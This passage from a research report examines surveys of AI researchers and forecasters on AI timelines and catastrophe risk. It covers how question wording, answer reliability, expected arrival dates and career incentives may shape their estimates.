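The 2023 respondents still seem to have been wrong about mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. Less than two years later, AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Solving contest problems is different from finding new theorems, but the expected 20-year gap is now hard to defend.

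For 15 of the 18 tasks in both surveys, later respondents gave later dates, which makes the 2016 forecasts look too optimistic. This is partly an artefact of the question, which asks how many years *from now* a task will take. A task that researchers in 2016 expected by 2020 therefore gets a later date in 2023 even if a system has already done it. The forecasts for HLMI are more informative. The date for a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then jumped to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT. A 13-year change in little more than a year suggests that most researchers had not expected the progress made in that time.

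Nobody seems to have published a test of whether researchers who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines forecast these milestones more accurately. The anonymised data would allow one, with roughly 100 respondents per task who had thought a lot about the subject and 55 who had thought little about it. Seniority looks like a poor guide, since neither citations nor time in the field significantly affected when researchers expected HLMI.

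### From predicting capability to predicting catastrophe

Some skill at forecasting AI progress should carry over to forecasting catastrophe, because someone who predicts well what models will be able to do is better placed to judge when they could, say, run a cyberattack unaided. Superforecasters' misses also weaken one reason for low catastrophe estimates. The sceptics in the 2023 follow-up to the XPT started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, but people who have been surprised by AI several times should give that observation less weight when thinking about AI.

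But benchmarks don't measure the steps between capability and catastrophe, such as whether training gives systems harmful goals. Suppose Tomasz and Ingrid forecast every benchmark perfectly and agree that AI has a 90% chance of surpassing people this century. If he thinks that would lead to catastrophe 1% of the time and she thinks 30%, they put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 0.9% and 27%, and no benchmark result would show whose estimate is more accurate.

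People already draw very different conclusions from the same measurements of AI's research ability, which is why METR and the Institute ran the pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters described in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects advanced AI to take decades. They differ crucially on how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI, so they could predict the same scores and still disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Skill at predicting benchmark scores also doesn't guarantee skill at predicting how people will react. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three.

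Then there is the forecaster who always expects fast progress. Say that Wanjiru gives an 80% chance to every question about whether AI will reach some score by December, and Ruth gives every one 20%. In a fast period, when AI reaches three-quarters of the targets, their average Brier scores are

Wanjiru: 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.19

Ruth: 0.75 × 0.8² + 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.49.

Wanjiru looks like a much better forecaster, although neither of them knows which targets AI will reach. In a slow period, when AI reaches only a quarter of the targets, they would swap scores. If people who expect fast progress also tend to be worried, a few fast years will make worried people look like better forecasters, whether or not their worry is justified.

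Real forecasters do change their predictions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* shows that three researchers known for expecting advanced AI soon, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, all moved their dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The AI Digest's respondents also erred in both directions, predicting scores that were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. Only questions like these, where AI reaches some targets quickly and others slowly, can distinguish insight from habitual optimism about technology.

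More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the new results to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

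## How much do the answers depend on the wording of the question?

Wording can shift AI researchers' forecasts by decades, but AI Impacts got fairly similar medians from the different versions of the catastrophe question it gave them. One change of format had a far larger effect on the public's answers, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of that test with AI researchers. "Technical engagement" here means time spent thinking about the risks and familiarity with safety concepts, because wording seems most likely to sway people who have thought little about a subject.

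### Dates that move by decades

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or format when the underlying question is the same. The clearest example in the 2023 AI Impacts survey concerns the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team asked a random half of respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues report that a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

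The two halves therefore disagreed about whether HLMI was more likely than not within 20 years, although they came from the same population. This could be because people who are unsure tend to write small numbers, which makes HLMI look close when they are asked for a number of years and distant when they are asked for a probability.

The 2016 survey had the same problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports framing effects in all of that survey's prediction questions, and notes that earlier research gives no clear guidance about which format is more accurate. AI Impacts gets its headline date of 2047 by combining answers from the two formats, but the combined date is not necessarily more accurate than the date from either format alone.

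The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the equivalent date for every *occupation* was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Both definitions are about feasibility, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year difference. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

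Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, and point out that the questions differed in other ways. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about occupations first estimated when four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about such a job first probably leads people to give a later date for the automation of all jobs.

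A survey can still measure change despite framing effects this large, as long as the wording stays the same. Even the 34-year figure from 2023 was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so researchers' timelines really had shortened.

### Four versions of the catastrophe question

The table gives the 2023 results for AI Impacts' three questions about extinction or disempowerment and its question about the long-run effects of HLMI.

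| Question | People | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The 51% is odd because it is for a narrower event than the 47%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so a consistent person can't think extinction by that route is more likely than extinction from AI by any route.

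Sampling error could account for the difference of four percentage points by itself. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 1,321 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 661) = about 2.4 percentage points,

so two groups with identical views would differ by at least four points about one time in eleven.

But consistent respondents should have given lower answers to the narrower question, about control. In Clarke and colleagues' 2020 survey, the median safety researcher assigned about half of the probability of catastrophe to misaligned AI, and the rest to war, misuse and other causes. An AI researcher who agreed with that split and put the total risk at 10% should have answered 5% to the question about control. If such answers had lowered the share giving at least 10% to 40%, the observed 51% would be 11 points too high, far more than chance can explain. In 2022, the narrower question also had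 the higher median (10% against 5%), though only about 150 people answered each version.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. But the only version of the question that did specify a mechanism got the highest answers. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine.

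Adding a one-century deadline to the question lowered the share giving at least 10% from 47% to 41%. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The drop is still small, which suggests that most people who considered the risk substantial expected any catastrophe to come within a century.

A bigger inconsistency appears in the means but not in the medians. Anyone who thinks HLMI would make catastrophe more likely should give "extremely bad" outcomes, assuming HLMI, at least as much probability as extinction or disempowerment without that assumption. Yet the mean was 9% for extremely bad outcomes and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment with no deadline. Some respondents may have considered disempowerment bad but not extremely bad. The format probably matters more, since respondents had to split 100% among five outcomes, including "extremely bad", in one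 question and could write any number in the other.

Some changes in wording make little difference. AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and for half the respondents it added work on biased AI systems to the list of examples. Their answers were practically the same as those of the other half.

### Lightning and lottery odds

The largest framing effect appeared in a survey of the public. As part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), Karger and colleagues asked 912 college graduates to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

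In a follow-up with people from the same sample, researchers gave examples of improbable events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues describe a drop for AI as well, by a factor of almost a million.

The follow-up changed two things at once, so we can't tell whether the examples or the odds format had more effect. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results, one reader argued that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so "1 in a thousand" feels like a high estimate of extinction while "0.1%" feels low. Another expected the examples to matter more, and proposed giving some people unlikely events as percentages and others likelier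 events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die.

It is also unclear which answers are closer to people's real views. Taken literally, the lower figure means that human extinction by 2100 is about fifty times less likely than a particular person being killed by lightning, which would be a very confident claim. The examples may have lowered people's answers, just as a percentage scale raises them.

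An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but was probably smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that a much smaller effect would still matter a great deal. If the change of format cut AI experts' estimates by a factor of only a thousand, their median of 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

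AI Impacts thinks its respondents are unlikely to write 5% when they mean something tiny. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0% or 1%. And if 5% meant a tiny chance, it would be hard to interpret the many answers of 10% or 50%. The group adds that, as far as it knows, the effect has been observed only once.

These are good reasons to doubt that researchers are rounding up a tiny number they have in mind, but they are less convincing if a researcher has no number in mind. Ruth, who has never considered the question, might choose 5% because it is a natural way to write "unlikely" on a scale from 0 to 100. If she were asked for odds and shown a list of rare accidents, she might just as sincerely write "1 in 100,000".

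Only an experiment can show whether examples such as lightning would change the answers of people who have thought about AI for years. Grace and colleagues reply that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher answers, but those people may not have compared that risk with the risk from lightning.

### Asking what worries researchers most

A University College London survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and did not ask for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the responses, collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 researchers who had posted AI papers to a preprint server. Of the 3,718 who answered the open question, 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

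Ananya Karanam sorted the answers by hand. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she calls the results a clear corrective to media hype about extinction, but adds that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

The 3.4% is a minimum for worries about catastrophe as this report defines it. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% about unspecified safety problems and 1.0% about disempowerment. Including all of these would bring the total to at most 12%, and probably less, because one answer could receive up to three codes and some of these people may not have had a permanent disaster in mind. Some answers about malicious use could also refer to catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic.

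The finding is compatible with a median catastrophe estimate of 5%, because a person's greatest worry need not be the most likely disaster or the worst one. Suppose Tomasz gives a 5% chance to AI wiping out humanity and a 95% chance to AI flooding elections with fake videos. He could reasonably name the videos as his greatest worry. If every researcher gave the same answers, the median catastrophe estimate would be 5% and nobody would name existential risk.

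In Grace and colleagues' 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,345 of the researchers rated how concerning eleven scenarios were. Of these, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe ranked seventh. Respondents to the same survey gave median catastrophe estimates of 5% or 10%.

Still, the UCL result suggests that researchers don't often think about catastrophe. A 5% chance of extinction would outweigh almost any other harm from AI in expected deaths. Few people decide what to worry about by expected deaths alone, but if researchers firmly believed the chance was 5%, one might expect more than a few in a hundred to mention the subject unprompted.

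About 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. O'Donovan and colleagues asked how much each person's job involved AI, but didn't report whether worries varied with it. They conclude that researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it, an old idea in the sociology of science. Their evidence is the variety of the answers. But a group can have varied worries even if each member is certain about their own, and no group further from the technology answered the same open question.

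### The dispute over probability questions

O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for the probability of extinction undermines a survey's value. They argue that it treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides the range of their views and their uncertainty, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that some questions required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be built, and that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

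AI Impacts asks about several topics in more than one way so that readers can see how much the wording matters. It also tested its questions on researchers who explained their thinking aloud as they answered. The group accepts that the forecasts are rough and often inconsistent, but argues that guesses are unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to regulate a technology is already guessing how dangerous it will be. If no good quantitative model exists, AI Impacts would rather have guesses from thousands of fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

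The group also considers its own sample better. It says the UCL survey had a 4% response rate, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey, but that includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3% of the 99,516 invited.

The open question doesn't suggest extinction, so it better shows what researchers care about without prompting. But unlike the probability question, it can't distinguish someone who puts the risk at 10% and worries more about jobs from someone who puts it at zero. Dietterich's objection about HLMI applies only to the question that assumes HLMI, and the three extinction questions don't assume it.

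### How unstable answers hide a correlation

If the same researcher would answer 3% on Monday and 15% on Friday, any link between engagement and estimates becomes harder to see. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people, as opposed to noise. When the noise in two measures is unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

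Suppose the true correlation between engagement and catastrophe estimates is 0.5, the reliability of the estimates is 0.5 and the reliability of the engagement measure is 0.7. The observed correlation would be

0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.7) = about 0.30.

Noise spreads out both sets of answers without making them move together any more closely, so the link looks weaker. The share of variation it appears to explain falls from 25% to 9%, and a study would need about 85 people instead of 29 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

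When comparing groups, random errors in people's estimates don't reduce the expected gap between the groups' means, though they make it harder to distinguish from chance. Errors in measuring engagement do reduce the gap, because they put people in the wrong group. If the true gap between two groups of equal size is ten percentage points, but one in five people in each group belongs in the other, the measured gap is only six points.

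The weak correlations earlier in this report could therefore understate the real ones. With the reliabilities used above, Field's correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and dismissing the risks as overstated would become −0.39. But those reliabilities are invented, and the correction also widens the 95% interval from (−0.40, −0.05) to (−0.68, −0.08). It also doesn't fix other problems, such as the possibility that the correlation comes entirely from a handful of safety researchers.

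Wording that changes everyone's estimate in the same proportion leaves the correlation with technical engagement unchanged. If new wording halved every estimate, the most worried people would still be the most worried. Wording hides a link when it affects people unevenly, or when a study combines answers to different versions of the question. The medians of 9% for people who had thought more about the risks and 5% for people who had thought less seem to combine answers in this way.

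Nobody seems to have measured the reliability of AI researchers' catastrophe estimates by asking the same people twice. In the 2023 follow-up to the XPT, the concerned group's answers about one imagined scenario changed a great deal after they thought about it more, but the group had only 11 people and the question was new to them. The anonymised AI Impacts data allow a rough check, because each respondent answered both the HLMI question and one of the extinction questions. A low correlation between a person's two answers would suggest a lot of noise, but a high one would be less informative, since people may remember their earlier answer and try to be consistent.

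### Unformed views or consistent medians?

AI Impacts says its finding that the median is at least 5% is robust, because four different questions produced medians of 5% or 10%. Another interpretation is that the answers are inconsistent because many researchers have no real estimate and make one up when surveyed.

The median answer can be stable even when individuals' answers are not. If 1,000 researchers drew their answers from a hat in which half the slips said 5% or less, the median would be close to 5% each time, even though none of them had any view. Averaging over thousands of people removes the noise in individual answers, but a study of whether more engaged people are more worried depends on those individual answers.

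The agreement among the four questions is also weaker evidence than it seems. All four asked for percentages and none gave examples of rare events, so they would share any distortion the percentage format causes.

The format can't be the whole explanation, though. Superforecasters in the XPT gave AI-caused extinction a median probability of 0.38%, so people can give small percentages when they want to. The repeated medians are fairly good evidence that the typical AI researcher doesn't dismiss the risk when asked about it directly, but much weaker evidence that she could justify answering 5% rather than 1% or 0.1%.

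### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Evidence is missing on whether wording has less effect on people who are more engaged with AI. If it does, the apparent link between engagement and worry could depend on how the question is asked. Suppose people who have thought little about AI risk answer 5% when asked for a percentage and 0.01% after reading about lightning, while people who have thought a lot about it answer 9% and 3%. The engaged group's estimate would be about twice as high in the first format and 300 times as high in the second. If engaged people's answers instead fell furthest, the link could disappear or reverse.

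A good experiment would first measure how much each researcher has thought about the risks and test how well they can apply safety concepts. It would then randomly assign each of them a question that uses either percentages or odds, with examples of rare events, common events or no examples. Comparing how much the wording changes estimates at each level of engagement would show whether more engaged researchers have firmer views. They might not, since philosophers with advanced degrees still showed order effects in the trolley experiments.

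Existing data allow a partial test of whether wording has less effect on people who have thought more about AI. About 1,700 people answered the HLMI question in one of its two formats in 2023, and AI Impacts knows how much thought each had given to smarter-than-human machines. Anyone with the anonymised answers could check whether the gap between 17 and 34 years is smaller among those who had thought a lot. The three extinction wordings are less useful because their effects are too small. If we compared the effect of naming loss of control between people who had thought more and less, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, three times the overall effect.

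Answers that stay the same across wordings could still come from memory. Wanjiru may have told friends "20%" so often that she will repeat it however the question is worded, whether or not she has good reasons for the number. Researchers could also ask a question she is unlikely to have rehearsed, such as the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2060 without killing anyone. If her answers to that question also held steady across formats, and were consistent with her answers to the familiar one, they would be better evidence of a considered view.

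## Do expectations of earlier advanced AI explain the link?

AI experts gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), probably in part because they expected advanced AI sooner. Little evidence suggests that such expectations also explain why researchers who have thought more about the risks give higher estimates, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. "Technical engagement" here means research specialty, seniority, alignment work or time spent thinking about the risks, depending on the study.

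### Two ways timelines could raise estimates

A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. Suppose Tomasz trains language models, sees them improve every few months, and comes to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2035 instead of 2060. If expecting it earlier raises his estimate of catastrophe, that expectation is a mediator between his work and his estimate. Earlier expectations can explain the link only if more technically engaged people expect HLMI sooner and expecting it sooner raises people's estimates of catastrophe.

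When a question about catastrophe has a deadline, expecting HLMI sooner raises a person's estimate. Someone who expects HLMI in 2120 can't give it much chance of killing everyone by 2100, however dangerous they think it is.

Earlier advanced AI would also leave people less time to prepare, which is a substantive reason to worry more. Portfolio, in its account of the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, notes that the date determines how long society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. This reason applies whether or not an estimate of catastrophe has a deadline.

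### How much a deadline can explain

Suppose two people agree that advanced AI, if it arrives by 2100, has a 5% chance of causing extinction by then. One is 90% sure that it will arrive in time, and the other is 40% sure. Their estimates of extinction by 2100 are

0.90 × 5% = 4.5% and 0.40 × 5% = 2%,

a ratio of 2.25. In the XPT, the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. For arrival alone to produce that ratio, the experts would have to be certain that advanced AI will arrive by 2100 while the superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance. Superforecasters on a newer panel gave a demanding form of advanced AI an 80% chance in 2026. They may have been more doubtful in 2022, but a rise from 13% would be enormous.

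When HLMI arrives within the century matters too, because a catastrophe might come long after it. Grace and colleagues asked the 2023 AI Impacts respondents how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions, and the median answers were 10% for two years after HLMI and 60% for 30 years after. Suppose extinction requires AI that capable, and has a 5% chance if such AI exists before 2100. Someone who is sure that HLMI will arrive in 2070 should then put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and someone who is sure it will arrive in 2098 should put it at 0.5%.

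Timing could therefore explain a good part of the XPT gap if the superforecasters expected advanced AI very late in the century. In the 2023 follow-up, the estimates of the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, were much closer to the concerned group's for the next thousand years than for this century. But even if superforecasters came to think that technology able to cause extinction would almost certainly exist by 2100, the sceptics' median for this century would be 0.75%, far below the concerned group's.

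A time limit in the question can't explain much of the gap in estimates between AI researchers who had thought more about the risks and those who had thought less, because most of them answered questions without one. In 2023, only about a quarter of the answers to AI Impacts' extinction questions were to the version with a 100-year limit, and that limit lowered estimates only slightly.

When a question about catastrophe sets no deadline, expected arrival dates directly affect the answers only if some people doubt that advanced AI will ever arrive. Hanania gives quartiles of 1% and 25% for the December 2024 survey. For such doubts alone to produce that range, even with a researcher at 25% certain that advanced AI will arrive, a researcher at 1% would have to give it only a 4% chance of ever existing.

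### Do engaged people expect HLMI sooner?

Senior researchers don't seem to expect HLMI earlier or later than junior researchers. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on HLMI dates in 2023, but each comparison covered only a little over 200 people. Judging by how much individual answers varied in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the difference between the most-cited and least-cited quarters would have a margin of error of about 13 years either way, so even a ten-year difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Senior researchers also don't give clearly higher risk estimates, so there is no clear link between seniority and risk estimates for timelines to explain.

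Time spent thinking is the more interesting measure because it does go with slightly higher catastrophe estimates. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines and about when HLMI would arrive, but they don't report HLMI dates by amount of thought. Only 7.6% had given HLMI's timing "a great deal" of thought. Anyone with the anonymised answers could quickly compare the dates.

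People who work on AI safety seem to expect advanced AI earlier. Among people due to attend the February 2026 summit on existential security, the median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033. Among conference authors polled in December 2024, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2042. These dates aren't directly comparable, because HLMI is a very demanding standard and the summit poll came 14 months later. The conference authors' median date had fallen by five years in the 14 months before December 2024, so a poll of them in February 2026 might have given a date close to 2037.

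The evidence on research specialty is mixed. AI experts in the XPT gave AGI by 2030 a much higher chance than superforecasters did, but computer scientists and economists on the newer panel made similar forecasts of AI progress.

### Do shorter timelines go with higher estimates?

If shorter timelines make people more worried, researchers' risk estimates should have risen as their HLMI dates moved closer. The AI Impacts surveys give this record:

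| Survey | Date for a 50% chance of HLMI | Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Median 5% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 2060 | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | Median 5%, mean 9% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | Not reported | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' expected date for advanced AI moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell by about a third. The share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%, a drop of about four standard errors.

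This question assumes HLMI and has no deadline, so expecting HLMI sooner couldn't raise the answers just by making it more likely to arrive in time. The comparison therefore tests whether having less time to prepare raises estimates. If each additional decade of preparation cut the risk by a fifth, losing 13 years should have raised the mean from 14% to about 19%, but the mean fell to 9%.

The comparison has a serious weakness because timelines were not the only thing that changed between the two surveys. ChatGPT, which came out in that period, probably made HLMI seem closer, but researchers could also have found it reassuring that a powerful new system mostly did what people asked. Governments had also begun to discuss regulation. Shorter timelines might have raised estimates while this reassurance and the prospect of regulation lowered them by more. The 2023 survey also covered four more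 publication venues than the 2022 survey, but this probably mattered little, since researchers from the original two venues answered much like the full sample.

Researchers' expectations about outcomes can also change when their timelines barely do. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved by one year, while the median probability of an *extremely good* outcome fell from 20% to 10%.

In the fourth survey, the predicted HLMI date came five years closer, and the median answer to the extinction question without a deadline rose from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites for 2023 to the 18.3% that Portfolio reports, so concern increased less than the medians suggest. Portfolio gives no new figure for extremely bad outcomes assuming HLMI, the measure that fell between the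 previous two surveys.

Researchers' preferences about the pace of AI progress suggest that many don't see extra time as the main source of safety. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster. By December 2024 each had 34%, although support for "much slower" progress had grown from 5% to 9%. A researcher could choose faster progress and still think that haste adds to the risk of extinction, if they expect the benefits to outweigh it. But if most researchers thought that lack of time was the chief danger, more of them would probably want to slow down.

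### Earlier dates in Asia

Taken alone, regional differences fit the idea that shorter timelines raise catastrophe estimates. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, and their median catastrophe estimate was twice that of respondents educated in North America or Europe.

However, the same groups all gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome assuming HLMI. If people educated in Asia were more worried because there would be less time to prepare, the difference should appear on that question too. A deadline is unlikely to explain their higher extinction estimates, since most respondents weren't given one and 11 years is a small part of a century.

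Researchers educated in Asia also gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome (15%, compared with 10% for those educated in North America) and a lower probability to an outcome that was bad on balance. They may expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad.

### The same people, asked about faster progress

The clearest evidence that timelines affect estimates comes from experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who estimated the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 under both slow and rapid AI progress. Their median estimate was 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. The same experts answered for both scenarios, so differences in personality or background can't explain the increase.

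These answers also limit how much timelines can explain. Suppose one person accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 60% chance and slow progress 40%, while another gives them 10% and 90%. Their overall estimates are

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8% and 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%.

The two people disagree strongly about how fast AI will advance, yet one's estimate is only 2.4 times the other's. Even if one were certain of rapid progress and the other of slow progress, the ratio would be five. In the XPT, AI experts' median for this kind of catastrophe was between five and six times the superforecasters', so timelines could explain the whole gap only if the two groups disagreed about them almost as much as possible. The panel's figures may even exaggerate the effect of speed, since people shown two contrasting scenarios may feel they should give different answers.

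### When timelines converge

By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected advanced AI later than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In both groups, the median forecast was an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

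If the two groups still disagree about extinction by 2100, timelines can't be the reason. If superforecasters' estimates have risen to match the experts', that would fit the idea that timelines caused much of the earlier gap. Asking all panelists the XPT's extinction question again would show which is the case, but the institute's published accounts of the 2026 forecasts don't include this comparison.

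Answers to related questions are only indirect evidence of how likely each group thinks extinction is. In the April and May survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Superforecasters therefore seem more optimistic, despite expecting AGI slightly sooner. But they gave a smaller AI disaster by 2050 a slightly higher chance than experts did. In the following survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected little change in how many of the world's ten largest economies are authoritarian.

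### Why a correlation wouldn't settle the matter

Nobody seems to have published the correlation between individual AI researchers' timelines and their catastrophe estimates. It could be calculated from the 2023 AI Impacts data, since 1,714 people gave usable HLMI dates and nearly everyone answered the question about extremely bad outcomes. The analysis would have to compare people who answered the HLMI question in the same format, because the format strongly affects the dates.

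Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between engagement and early timelines, 0.3 between early timelines and catastrophe estimates, and 0.2 between engagement and catastrophe estimates. A standard mediation analysis predicts the estimates from engagement and timelines together. The weight on timelines is

(0.3 − 0.3 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.26.

Multiplying this by the 0.3 correlation between engagement and timelines gives about 0.08, the part of the link that appears to run through timelines. That is 40% of the 0.2 total, so researchers might report that timelines "explain 40%" of the link.

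The calculation would give the same 40% if the causes ran in a different order. Perhaps people who already expect HLMI soon become worried and therefore start reading about the risks. Their timelines would then cause both the worry and the engagement, and engagement would affect neither timelines nor worry. Worry could also come first, if frightened people pay more attention to signs of rapid progress. Correlations from a single survey can't show which of these accounts is correct.

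Unreliable answers about timelines could also make timelines look like a minor factor when they account for nearly all of the link. If only half of the variation in stated timelines reflects lasting differences between people, correcting for this raises the two correlations that involve timelines from 0.30 to 0.42, and raises the estimated share of the link that runs through timelines from 40% to 88%.

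AI Impacts assigned the two date formats at random, which makes its survey close to an experiment on this. If stating an early date makes people more worried, the half whose format led to earlier dates should also give extremely bad outcomes a higher probability, provided they answered the date question first. With about 850 people in each half, the difference in the share giving such outcomes at least a 10% chance would have a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. Finding no difference would be hard to interpret, though, because the format may change the number people write down without changing when they expect HLMI.

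Repeated surveys of the same people would show whether timelines or worry changes first. In both 2025 and 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance in 2040 for the Forecasting Research Institute. If the institute also collected their AGI dates and extinction estimates every year, it could check whether people become more worried in the year after they move their AGI dates closer, or whether the worry comes first. A dramatic new AI model could still change both at once.

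## Do careers, funding and status push estimates up or down?

Incentives push catastrophe estimates in both directions, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger. In the most direct comparison, the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate was 5% among both industry and academic researchers. "Technical engagement" here means alignment work or capabilities research, since employers and funders pay for both.

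### Who gains from which answer

Wanjiru has her alignment job because her employer takes the risk seriously. If everyone decided the danger was negligible, she would lose her job and much of her standing, though she could probably earn a good living training models instead. But her job only requires the risk to be worth working on, and an estimate of 5% justifies it as well as 50% does. An estimate of 99% might undermine it, because funders have little reason to pay for work that will almost certainly fail. Her incentives therefore give her a reason to avoid answering 0.01%, but they hardly explain why some alignment researchers answer 70%.

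Staff at AI companies often hold equity. Fortune (2026) quotes Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI and founded a company, as saying that his locked-up OpenAI shares are "this huge proportion of my net worth". He suspects that most of his former colleagues don't dwell on theirs. Money can still influence people who don't dwell on it. An employee who came to think that the work paying for their house might kill their children could resign or lower their estimate of the risk, and lowering the estimate is easier.

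Claims of great danger can also make a company look valuable, because a technology that could end humanity must be powerful. Time reported that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. But alarming claims also make regulation more likely, which could reduce a company's value.

Academics mainly have their reputations at stake. Ruth could lose standing by sounding alarmist in a department that treats extinction as science fiction, or by dismissing the risk in one that takes Hinton's and Bengio's warnings seriously. Researchers who study discrimination or privacy also compete with AI safety for attention and grants, which gives them a reason to play down extinction risk.

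There are so many possible motives that anyone can find one to explain an estimate after seeing it. If an alignment researcher at Anthropic gives a 30% chance of catastrophe, a critic can say she is protecting her job, and if she gives 1%, the critic can say she is protecting her equity. Such explanations deserve little weight until someone uses them to predict a result in advance.

### Lying, wishful thinking and job choice

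Money could lower Tomasz's stated estimate in several ways. He might privately believe 10% and tell a journalist 2%. He might have talked himself into believing 2%. Or he might have believed 2% all along and got the job only because people who believed 10% turned it down.

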